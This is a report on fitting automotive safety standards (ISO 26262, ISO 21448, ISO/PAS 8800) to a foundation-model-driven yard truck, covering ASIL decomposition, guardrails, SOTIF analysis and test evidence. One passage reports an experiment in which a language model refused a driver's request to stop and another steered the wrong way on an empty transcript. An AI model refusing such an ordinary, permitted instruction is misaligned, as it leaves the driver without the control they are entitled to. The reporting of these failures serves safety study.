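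The model is also a component that another company built for other purposes. Ward (2024) explains in *Developments in ISO 26262* that anyone reusing an existing component has to show that it can meet the safety requirements allocated to it, at their ASIL, and that it has architectural properties such as freedom from interference. A supplier's general benchmark scores would not demonstrate either.

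Engineers can sometimes move the highest integrity level to a simpler part by limiting what a failure can do. In an early version of the roadworks truck, the goal of staying on the hard shoulder was rated ASIL D, so the cameras, the control logic and the steering all had to meet that level. Stolte and colleagues added a limit on the steering angle, so that a fault in the lane-keeping would make the truck drift into the next lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The ASIL D requirement moved to the limiter, and the requirement for the lane-keeping dropped to ASIL B.

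A guardrail is meant to do the same for a foundation model. But the yard truck's guardrail has to detect people, which is harder than checking the truck's own steering angle, the only check the steering limiter had to make.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Mohan lists the splits that ASIL decomposition permits, and an ASIL D requirement has three. The letter in brackets records the original level.

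| Split | Possible allocation on the truck | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL C(D) + ASIL A(D) | Guardrail at C, model at A | Meet the whole requirement by itself, developed to ASIL A |
| ASIL B(D) + ASIL B(D) | Guardrail at B, model at B | Meet the whole requirement by itself, developed to ASIL B |
| ASIL D(D) + QM(D) | Guardrail at D, model at QM | Nothing beyond ordinary quality management |

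In a decomposition, each element with a safety requirement must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. The truck's builder therefore couldn't make the guardrail responsible for pedestrians in daylight and the model responsible for those at night. Engineers can also split a requirement again, so in principle four ASIL A elements could together carry an ASIL D requirement, but this would depend heavily on the elements being independent of each other.

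Freedom from interference rules out only cascading failures, in which a fault in one element causes another to fail. Independence also rules out common-cause failures. If engineers cannot show sufficient independence, both redundant requirements keep the initial ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). If they could not show it for the truck's B + B split, both components would have to meet ASIL D.

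The evidence comes from dependent-failure analysis. BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), the British edition of the relevant part, contains a framework for it. Engineers look for anything the two elements share, ask how it could defeat both, and then remove it or control it. On the truck, the analysis might begin like this:

| Shared factor | How both could fail | Possible remedy |
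|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage dip restarts both computers | Separate supplies |
| Position estimate | Both place the truck two metres too far left | The guardrail measures distances from the truck with its own lidar |
| Path message | A malformed path crashes the guardrail | Check the format and set a time limit |
| Brakes | Both order a stop, and the brakes do not respond | A second braking circuit |
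| Fog | The cameras and the lidar both miss a worker | Another kind of sensor, or a lower speed limit in fog |

This method is poorly suited to fog, because neither sensor has a fault. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls checking for independence "non-trivial" when the elements have performance limits, and suggests numerically analyzing how those limits interact with software faults.

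Dependence is also a concern when both halves of a B + B split are foundation models. The models might share a pretrained base, and even models from different companies may have learned from many of the same web images. If few of those images showed people crouching beside trailers, both models could miss the same worker, even if they ran on separate computers with separate power supplies.

The independence rule also applies to the D + QM split, but the builder has less to prove. The safety argument doesn't rely on the model to detect people, so it still holds if fog obscures the view of the model's cameras. The builder must still show that the model can't crash or overload the guardrail, or feed it misleading data.

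### Five conflicts with machine learning

The first two splits require the model to meet ASIL A or B, and therefore the software rules in Part 6. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found five areas of conflict between machine learning and the first edition of the standard, in hazard analysis and in software development.

ISO 26262 counts a possible source of harm as a hazard only if a malfunction is behind it. Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition because people can also be harmed when they trust a working system too much, as when a driver stops watching the road. The automotive industry has since addressed much of this problem in a separate standard, ISO 21448, leaving ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions.

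They were less worried about faults. Machine learning has faults of its own, for instance in the training set or the network's structure, and they wanted tools designed to find those faults. But the resulting failure is still an incorrect output for some input, so they concluded that the existing failure analysis applied. That is true but gives an engineer little to work with. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision.

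The third conflict is that a training set takes the place of a specification but is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues thought some tasks, including recognising a pedestrian, might be impossible to specify fully. They proposed partial specifications, such as a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Such a rule removes false detections, but the truck's main danger is failing to detect a person. They also doubted that more data alone could reduce errors enough for a high ASIL. They called for redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, or a "safety envelope" that restricts the learned component to known safe behaviour. The truck's guardrail is similar to this envelope.

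Their fourth conflict, over the use of one network for the whole driving task, has had the fewest answers since and bears most directly on foundation models. The fifth came from a review of the 75 software techniques listed in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units and 41 to the software architecture. Salay and colleagues sorted the unit-level techniques into three groups. Some, such as testing boundary values, work on a learned component unchanged. Engineers can also inject faults by breaking links in a network or changing its weights at random. Others, such as the walk-through, in which a team reads through the code, need adapting. The rest, such as the rule against using one variable name for two things, make sense only for code.

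About 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques, or some 14, fell into the last group, leaving around 20 that carried over directly or with changes. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly belonged to the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, it could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers find ones that suit a neural network.

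Radlak and colleagues, several of whom worked for the certifier exida, give a higher figure from the same line of research. They report that 70% of the highly recommended unit techniques can be used or adapted, but that the research did not cover how well those techniques catch the new kinds of failure. This omission matters more than the exact percentage, because a tester can try boundary values on a camera image without learning much about whether the model will detect a crouching worker.

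Radlak and colleagues also answered part of the 2017 critique by Salay and colleagues, which had treated machine learning as a way to implement individual software units. Radlak and colleagues instead assign the extra work, such as data requirements and labelling checks, to documents that ISO 26262 already requires, from the definition of the item through to monitoring after release. A maker must produce each document or justify leaving it out. This gives an assessor familiar documents to inspect, but it doesn't set a performance threshold for the model.

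### No stable unit to verify

Part 6 assumes that engineers build software from units that they can develop and test separately before joining them. A network that turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands has no such units. Salay and colleagues argue that even if engineers could identify parts with distinct functions inside the trained network, those parts would emerge from training, and retraining on slightly different data could change them arbitrarily.

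Salay and colleagues added that end-to-end learning can sometimes need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. They recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level.

The count of usable techniques in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) depends on that restriction. The paper assumes that conventional code connects the learned units, so the 41 architecture-level techniques still apply. According to the paper, these include independent parallel redundancy, which Part 6 highly recommends at ASIL D and which can mean different software in each path. If one model does everything, there is no software architecture inside it to which the 41 techniques can be applied.

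Later work has mostly avoided the problem. Radlak and colleagues exclude end-to-end learning from their proposal, though developers have since moved towards it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes vision-language-action models as combining perception, reasoning and action in a single framework, which is the form that Salay and colleagues advised against. The yard truck uses this kind of model.

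Freezing the weights would stop the internal structure from changing, but it would not remove the non-separability described in clause 9.2.2 of TR 5469. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers who add training data to reduce one risk still cannot test the effect of that data separately.

The truck has two conflicting safety goals, to brake for people and to avoid braking when nothing is there. In conventional software, engineers could assign each goal to its own module and verify one module to ASIL D and the other to ASIL C. The model uses the same weights for both goals, so extra training on pedestrians may make the truck brake more often for shadows.

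### Redundancy inside a model

Kirchner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich propose restoring the split within the model. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, each type of sensor gets its own encoder, a network that turns raw input into a list of numbers. An attention mechanism combines the encoders' outputs in one shared representation, which decoders turn into driving commands or a map of nearby objects. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder should still supply enough information to keep driving. The team compares the separate encoders to redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition, and the attention mechanism to the voting used in conventional safety hardware.

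The comparison stops holding where the encoders feed into a shared representation. Decomposition requires each element to satisfy the original requirement on its own, and an encoder can't do that because it only produces numbers, which a decoder must interpret before the truck can brake. Every braking decision must pass through the shared representation and the decoder, so both keep the full ASIL D.

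Attention also gives one encoder a way to disturb the other. In simplified form, it gives each input *i* a score *sᵢ* and a weight of

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

Suppose the camera and lidar inputs each score 2, so each has a weight of 0.5. Low sun then dazzles the camera, and its meaningless output happens to score 5. The camera's weight rises to 0.95 and the lidar's falls to 0.05, although the lidar is working correctly and may be the only sensor that has detected the person. Real models have many inputs and layers, and training may teach them to discount a dazzled camera. Still, an independence argument would have to exclude this kind of cascading failure, which the structure permits. Switching off the camera in a test would not rule it out, because a model that copes well with a missing input may cope badly with a misleading one.

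The Munich team's implementation has even less separation than the concept. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps and aligns the result with the camera feed, then passes the combined data to one Vision Transformer, a standard image network. Only the text has a separate encoder. An error in the calibration between lidar and camera would thus affect the combined data before it reached any encoder. The team leaves three tasks to future work: verifying that the representations are independent, monitoring the fusion, and testing whether the system keeps operating through real failures.

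The design may well make a model more robust. To qualify for decomposition, though, the two sensor paths would have to be trained separately and have separate outputs, and a simple rule outside the model would have to brake the truck if either output signals a stop. The truck would then lose the benefit of combining the sensors' information in a shared representation. Each path would also still have to meet ASIL B by itself, or one path ASIL A and the other ASIL C, so the conflicts over Part 6 would remain.

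### Giving the guardrail the whole requirement

For a foundation model, this leaves the D + QM split as the practical choice, with the guardrail taking the entire ASIL D requirement and the model taking none of it. TR 5469 suggests a similar design change that separates the risk from the learned model and so moves the model to Usage Level C. But ISO 26262 then requires less of the model. A Class III model has no known route to certification at Level C, whereas a QM model needs only ordinary quality management, provided the guardrail meets the whole requirement.

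The guardrail has to do so whatever path the model proposes, in all the conditions the truck is meant to work in. Everything the guardrail depends on, including its lidar, computer and connection to the brakes, inherits ASIL D unless the builder splits the requirement again. Hardware on the model's side may also have to meet some ASIL D requirements. The consultancy FS Micro reads Part 9 as keeping the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures even for a QM(D) element.

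It is harder to decide how the guardrail should recognise people. If it uses a neural network, that network becomes an ASIL D component, and the builder faces the same conflicts with Part 6 at the highest integrity level. The alternative is a written rule to brake for any solid object in the truck's path. This rule does not have to distinguish people from other objects, but it will also stop the truck for a drifting cardboard box.

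A needless stop is only a nuisance on the closed site, but on the road it is the ASIL C hazard in the truck's table. Stolte and colleagues gave the same level to unintended hard braking in a convoy. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that the standard offers little help here because it tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function switches off, while an automated vehicle has to keep operating. The road truck's guardrail must therefore brake for every person, rarely brake for anything harmless, and still control the truck after a fault.

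An ASIL D rating would not show that the guardrail can do all this. Part 9 states that it does not address the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so a guardrail with faultless code and hardware could earn the rating and still miss a worker. The D + QM split removes the model from the ASIL calculation, and the main uncertainty becomes how well the lidar can detect people. ISO 21448 covers errors of this kind, as does ISO/PAS 8800 for AI components.

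### The third edition of ISO 26262

The third edition is still a working draft. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* lists the second version of the Part 1 draft, whose comment period closed on 3 March 2026. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the training firm Omnex, appears to count the drafts differently. It schedules a second draft for the last quarter of 2026, a draft for public enquiry a year later, and publication in the second quarter of 2028. In January 2024, Ward expected publication at the end of 2027.

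UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt how Part 6 is applied to machine learning, extend an annex on software configuration to cover it, and add guidance on handling training data. These would be some of the changes Salay and colleagues asked for in 2017. UL also expected the edition to align with ISO/PAS 8800, though Ward questioned how the committees could keep the documents aligned when AI was moving so fast.

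These were early expectations, and the committee may not adopt them all. In July 2026, Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in neural networks, among the gaps for the committees to address. Part 6 had drawn the most comments, about 300. Neither UL nor Omnex mentions a rule for decomposing a requirement within a single model.

The draft scope also exempts systems already under development when the edition comes out. If the freight company's supplier starts work on the road truck now, the 2018 edition will still apply to it, even if the truck goes on sale after 2028.

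## Handling errors that are not faults under SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make a vehicle depart from it, according to the introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). But a working camera connected to bug-free software can still produce an image in which a crouching worker looks like a sack. A search for faults would miss this problem because nothing has failed.

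ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO published a provisional version in 2019, then a full standard in 2022 that covers all levels of driving automation and the period after sale. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI.

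Both documents apply to series-production road vehicles, so strictly they cover only the road-going yard truck. The maker of the closed-site truck could still adopt the method voluntarily, and an ISO committee draft, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, would extend it to construction machines.

### From a hidden worker to a collision

Suppose a worker beside the truck's path crouches behind a pallet to cut the wrapping, with only their head and one shoulder showing. ISO (2022) defines a term for each step from this scene to any resulting harm. The truck examples and figures in this section are invented.

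| Term | Meaning | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition of the scenario that sets off the unsafe reaction | The pallet hides most of the worker |
| Performance insufficiency | A technical limitation | The model rarely recognises a person from a head and a shoulder |
| Insufficiency of specification | A gap or mistake in the specification | No rule makes the truck slow down beside pallets |
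| Output insufficiency | A poor output from one element | The model proposes a path that passes too close |
| Hazardous behaviour | Unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle | The truck drives on at 20 km/h |

"Functional insufficiency" covers both performance insufficiencies and specification insufficiencies. ISO acknowledges that one could call these systematic faults, but keeps the two categories separate because they need different remedies. For example, better code review would not help a model recognise a road shoulder.

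If the truck has a guardrail, the model's mistake alone doesn't cause a collision. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because harm also requires a shortfall in another element. The pallet causes both the model's mistake and the guardrail's shortfall, because it hides the worker from the cameras and the lidar.

### The steps of ISO 21448

Engineers start by describing the function and its design. They then list the vehicle's possible hazardous behaviours and drop those that people can generally control or that cause no harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that this analysis extends beyond the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The truck's engineers would also consider what happens if a dispatcher sends it out in fog that its instructions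 exclude.

The remaining behaviours don't receive an ASIL. The engineers set an acceptance criterion for each one, then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause the behaviour. If the risk looks too high, they change the function and repeat the analysis. The options in ISO 21448 include improving the system, restricting what it does and handing control to someone else.

For the worker behind the pallet, the simplest change is probably a speed restriction beside every pallet, which doesn't require the truck to recognise the worker. If the worker can lean into the path 1.5 metres ahead, and the truck takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in time only below about 9.5 km/h.

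The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

| Area | Kind of scenario | Example | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A worker stands upright in daylight | Confirm that the truck still copes |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A worker crouches behind a pallet | Reduce the risk and test the result |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A wet plastic sheet hides a worker from both sensors, and nobody has thought of it | Search for such cases and estimate the risk that remains |
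| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An unfamiliar trailer colour makes no difference | Nothing specific |

For Area 2, engineers can write concrete tests. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how they turn a triggering condition into a test scenario and judge the vehicle's response as pass or fail. For Area 3, ISO 21448 recommends exploring real-world scenarios and testing fleets over long periods. Discovering the plastic sheet would move it into Area 2, but someone would still have to change the truck to make it safer.

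### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion represents a tolerable level of risk. ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify one. For example, engineers can show that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as safe as a comparable system already in use.

In the standard's example, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate that engineers calculate from traffic statistics. Engineers could set the yard truck's target the same way. If human-driven yard trucks worked 50 million hours a year and struck five people, the benchmark would be one collision per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers can add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

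An annex to ISO 21448 lets them break a collision rate into two parts:

collision rate = frequency of the triggering condition × probability of failure when it occurs.

If the truck meets a worker hidden behind a pallet once every 500 hours, and would hit them unless it reacted, it can fail in at most one of every 20,000 such encounters. That failure rate would use up the whole risk allowance on one triggering condition. The calculation also assumes that the encounter frequency is fixed, but a model that more often routes the truck between stacked pallets would raise it. Betschinske and colleagues report a similar objection to another calculation in the standard, which converts a rate of harm into a rate of hazardous behaviour. The objection is that a continuously driving system influences which situations it meets.

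A validation target, such as no hazardous behaviour during a stated number of hours, is the value engineers use to argue that they have met the criterion. If the failure rate is constant, the number of hours is three divided by the rate, as it is for the SIL bands' testing times.

Before release, engineers review the results of every step and write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument supports a recommendation for release. After release, they must monitor vehicles in the field and check whether they estimated the risk correctly.

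### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI components

ISO/PAS 8800 applies once engineers have given an AI component a job that affects safety. Hazard analysis stays under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI's safety requirements, architecture, data, testing, safety analysis and operation, along with the tools used to build it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) says the first task is to decide what each standard covers. The AI system and its models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while the hardware and conventional software that run them stay under ISO 26262.

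The lifecycle is iterative. If the AI meets a requirement only in some conditions, its developers must report the limit to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who may then have to add a safeguard or narrow the conditions of use.

ISO/PAS 8800 may not apply to a model behind a guardrail. Its guidance is for AI that may foreseeably be given safety requirements, which ISO says corresponds to Usage Levels A1, A2 and C of TR 5469. Under the D + QM split, the yard truck's guardrail takes the whole ASIL D requirement, so the model could fall outside that scope. But if the safety argument relies on a limit to how often the model proposes a dangerous path, that limit is a safety requirement on the model, and the guidance is relevant.

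ISO/PAS 8800 also has its own causal model, which *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains as a chain. A weakness in development undermines a safety-related property such as robustness, the weakened property leads to wrong outputs, and these can contribute to a hazard. If the truck's developers photographed only standing workers, the model may be less robust to changes in posture, overlook the crouching worker and propose an unsafe path.

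This chain gives engineers less certainty than an ordinary fault analysis. A programmer who corrects a wrong stopping distance can show that the fault is gone. Adding pictures of crouching workers to the training data makes the model's error less likely, but engineers cannot locate the error in the weights to show that it is gone.

### BSI's stop-sign detector

The most detailed public example comes from BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a camera-based detector of road signs through one pass of the lifecycle. A vehicle-level analysis sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins leaves unspecified. From this and the vehicle's braking distance, engineers derive three requirements:

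- Detect a stop sign in the correct location in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames in which there is no stop sign.
- Place each detected sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures depend heavily on how errors cluster. If the detector missed 5% of frames at random, it would almost never miss every frame of the same sign. But a detector that always detected nineteen signs and never detected the twentieth would also score about 95%. Hawkins therefore has the system architect specify how many detections the vehicle needs for each sign. Later stages must also filter out false alarms, because at 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate would produce a false alarm about every three seconds.

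The developers then translate the requirements into a testable target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit. The detector must reach the target across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The developers must also justify that the target satisfies all three original requirements, since a good average could hide a poor result on one of them.

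The data requirements follow from these conditions. In the BSI case, the images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, show signs used on UK roads, have complete bounding boxes, include equal numbers of each sign and cover every viable combination of conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that insufficiencies found in operation should also feed back into the AI's safety requirements, so the dataset may have to change after release.

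The developers start with about 52,000 images, taken in Germany, of 43 classes of sign. They remove signs that don't occur in Britain, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. The dataset has too few images of heavy rain, so they create synthetic ones, partly with generative AI.

The last data requirement is hard to meet because the listed levels of the six conditions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for all 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations can't occur, and synthetic images can fill gaps, but one image would provide little evidence about any combination anyway.

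The architecture also provides some protection. A conventional component can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the detector, and the rejection can trigger a safe state. Annexes to ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 list further measures, including redundancy, calibrated confidence scores and ways to handle inputs unlike the training data. Another annex covers how to identify software units within neural networks, the problem Salay and colleagues raised in 2017.

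People who had no part in development prepare the final test images, with extra cases such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. In altered images, the selected detector keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This limit is useful, but someone still has to convert it into metres of visibility on a real road. The score also doesn't establish by itself that the detector meets the stated aim of spotting signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver.

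Hawkins builds the assurance argument alongside this work, so each requirement, dataset and test result supports a claim about the detector. An assessor can trace a stop-sign requirement to particular images and then to a test result, which provides much of the traceability that a trained network lacks.

### Applying the method to the crouching worker

The truck's builder could adapt the BSI case for a separate neural network that detects people.

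| Stage | Stop-sign detector | Person detector on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-level limit | A permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles | One failure in 20,000 encounters with a hidden worker |
| Component requirement | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Detection in eight of every ten consecutive frames within 15 metres, if a quarter of the body is visible |
| Conditions | Weather, light, obscured and damaged signs | The same weather and light, plus posture, clothing and the object hiding the worker |
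| Data | Every viable combination of conditions | Workers crouching, kneeling and lying behind pallets in each condition |
| Reported limit | A maximum level of fog | No reliable detection if less than a quarter of the body is visible |

The reported limit matters most for the guardrail, because once the vehicle's engineers know that the detector can't find a nearly hidden worker, they can add the speed rule for pallets. The rule needs its own evidence, since the guardrail must either recognise a pallet or slow the truck beside any object large enough to hide someone. That is easier than recognising a shoulder, but in a crowded yard the truck might have to drive at 9 km/h for most of the day.

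### Where the method strains for a foundation model

The truck's model does much more than detect people. According to ISO's scope statement, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of established machine learning but does not focus on the details of specific methods, "e.g. deep neural networks". Builders who use a foundation model must therefore work out much of the method themselves.

The BSI case describes its road conditions with six features. Nobody has made such a list for the truck's model, which also accepts instructions in plain words, such as "take the trailer to dock 6 once Maria has finished with that pallet". The model's response depends on the wording, the scene and how the two relate, and no table of weather and lighting covers those combinations.

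An experiment with voice commands shows the kind of error such a table would miss. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) spoke 30 driving commands to an open-source system called Talk2Drive, using four language models in turn. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another run, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the speech recogniser passed Claude Opus 4.5 an empty transcript, and the model responded with a lane change to the left.

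Thirty commands are too few to establish a failure rate, and newer models may not make the same mistakes. Feakins and colleagues present the failures only as evidence that they can happen. That possibility matters to an engineer working on Area 3 because a refusal to stop has nothing to do with fog, glare or a damaged sensor. The researchers link it to the model's general training in when to decline a request, which the carmaker doesn't control.

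The stop-sign detector has a single job, with a correct answer for each image. The truck's model recognises people, reads dock numbers, interprets instructions and plans a path, but it outputs only the path. If it steers around a pallet near a worker, a tester can't tell whether it detected the worker or only the pallet. A yard also has many acceptable paths, so the tester can't mark a path right or wrong as easily as a bounding box.

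The builder could also train the model to report the people it detects. This would provide something to measure, but the report might not match the information that the model uses to plan. The model could correctly list the worker and still drive too close. The builder would need to test the paths separately and repeat all the tests after retraining.

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a managed lifecycle for the datasets used to develop an AI system, including safety analysis and traceability to the AI's safety requirements. The truck's builder can do this for the yard images it uses for fine-tuning, but probably not for the supplier's pretraining data, which the builder did not collect. The builder faces the same obstacle under TR 5469.

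The BSI case is a partial precedent. Its developers reuse weights from an autonomous truck, on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar enough. That is plausible for two road vehicles, but it would be much harder to argue for a model trained on text and images from across the web, because the builder can't describe the scenes in its training data.

Evidence from the supplier wouldn't solve the problem either. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and makes earlier proofs or validations obsolete. The safety case then rests mainly on tests of the finished model. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists independence among the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 expects of datasets. Public test images may not be independent, because they may already have been in the pretraining data.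 The builder can avoid this by photographing new scenes in its own yards, which is expensive but practical.

### What ISO/TS 5083 contributes

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. It gives the road truck's engineers the vehicle-level context for their hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. ISO says that Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The annex's draft title, as given in Simkin (2023), *AI and Functional Safety*, also included cybersecurity, so the annex was meant to cover more than perception errors.

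The specification may not settle how much evidence is enough. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft suggesting that Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, get about as much road testing as current Level 2 systems, which need constant supervision. They add that deriving the test distance for higher levels in the same way as for Level 2 gives an infeasible target. The yard truck has nobody in the cab, so its builder could hardly rely on the draft's suggestion.

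### Do these documents close the gap?

Some researchers think ISO/PAS 8800 largely fills the gap that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) leave for AI, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) presents it that way. There is good evidence for this view on process. Shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, Ullrich and colleagues criticised automotive standards for lagging behind general AI standards on data and the lifecycle. ISO/PAS 8800 now has a reference lifecycle and a full clause on data.

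Scholz and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the document begins to close the gap, but they found so little guidance on combining the three standards that they proposed their own joint lifecycle.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that the existing standards don't provide this conversion for Level 3 driving. In the BSI case, the conversion is from missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames. Hawkins explains what the calculation should consider, but doesn't publish it.

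Feakins and colleagues found the existing solutions incomplete for language models. They wrote a safety argument for an AI that controls steering but could not finish the parts on delay or on value alignment, meaning whether the system behaves as people intend. ISO/PAS 8800 covers alignment in only a few short sections. One of its suggestions is to specify values, which in practice often means writing instructions into the model's prompt.

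ISO's description is closer to the critics' view. According to the document's introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk, so the document concentrates on principles for a project-specific argument. Under those principles, an assessor of a small detector with labelled outputs has a fairly short list of numbers to challenge. For the truck's foundation model, the principles identify the missing evidence but don't provide a way to obtain most of it.

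### Revisions under way in 2026

ISO is revising both documents. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* project page. The scope listed there matches that of the 2022 edition, so it does not indicate any special treatment of foundation models.

The changes to ISO/PAS 8800 are larger. In February 2026, ISO marked the specification for revision into a full International Standard, and on 7 October it registered the first two parts of a new series. ISO intends Part 1 to define the vocabulary. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will refine them for specific methods such as machine learning.

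Two technical reports that ISO began on 2 June 2026 may help sooner. One is on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and could add to BSI's single worked example. The other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could address the lack of agreed measures for a model that outputs only a path.

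## Gathering test evidence on the model

The truck's model outputs only a path, so a tester has to treat it as one indivisible part, giving it scenes and instructions and counting the paths that fail. Conventional software can also be tested by following the structure of its code, which partly matches the structure of the problem. A tester who has run every branch of the guardrail's code has therefore also covered many of the situations its programmer had in mind. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, most models built from data lack this match, which makes many established techniques inefficient or useless. For example, a set of tests could activate every unit in the truck's network without including a crouching worker.

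### What failure-free running can show

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, then *n* hours without one give a 95% upper limit on λ of about 3/n per hour, by the same calculation as for the SIL bands. Showing that the truck meets its target therefore requires 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years of continuous running. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

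Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at even stricter targets, such as the one failure in a billion hours expected of critical aircraft systems. They showed how little a clean record says about the future. If engineers begin with no opinion about λ, then after *n* failure-free hours their belief about it has the density n·e^(−λn). The chance of getting through another *n* hours is

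∫₀^∞ e^(−λn) · n·e^(−λn) dλ = 1/2.

A truck that had run for 3,400 years without a failure would have only a 50% chance of running another 3,400 without one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody can establish such extreme reliability by testing alone, and that anyone who is confident in it after testing must have had strong reasons for confidence beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to road deaths. The American rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet of 100 would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take about 12.5 years at 25 mph, day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

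### Testing only the dangerous moments

Nearly all of those hours would be uneventful, so testers can save time by staging only the encounters that matter. In the earlier example, the truck met a worker hidden behind a pallet once every 500 hours and was allowed to fail in at most one of every 20,000 encounters. By the same 3/n rule, 60,000 encounters without a failure would support that limit. These would take 30 million hours of normal operation, but only 1,000 hours of testing if each staged encounter lasts one minute.

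A refinement called importance sampling mixes common and rare scenes. If a scene occurs with frequency *f* in the yard and *g* in the test, each failure in it counts as *f*/*g* of a failure. For example, if fog occurs in one in 10,000 real encounters but one in ten test encounters, a failure in fog counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Both methods depend on knowing how often each situation occurs. If workers actually crouch behind pallets once every 50 hours, the same 60,000 successes support a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target. Neither method covers scenes nobody thought to include, such as the wet plastic sheet that hides a worker from both sensors.

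### How far to trust a simulator

Most of these 60,000 encounters would take place in simulation, because no company would have a real person crouch in front of a truck that many times. In a simulator, the tester also always knows exactly where the worker is. TR 5469 lists four attributes for assessing a set of simulation tools before relying on it. The truck examples are invented.

| Attribute | What the assessor asks | On the truck |
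|---|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | Do the tools suit this test and its conditions? | They can render wet plastic, stacked pallets and unusual postures |
| Capability | Which faults can the tests reveal, and how close to reality must they be? | The builder states how far a simulated worker's lidar returns may differ from a real one's |
| Correctness | Are the tools' own data and algorithms sound? | Simulated workers don't pass through pallets |
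| Accuracy | Do the results match measurements from the real world? | The builder stages 200 scenes with dummies and compares them with simulated copies |

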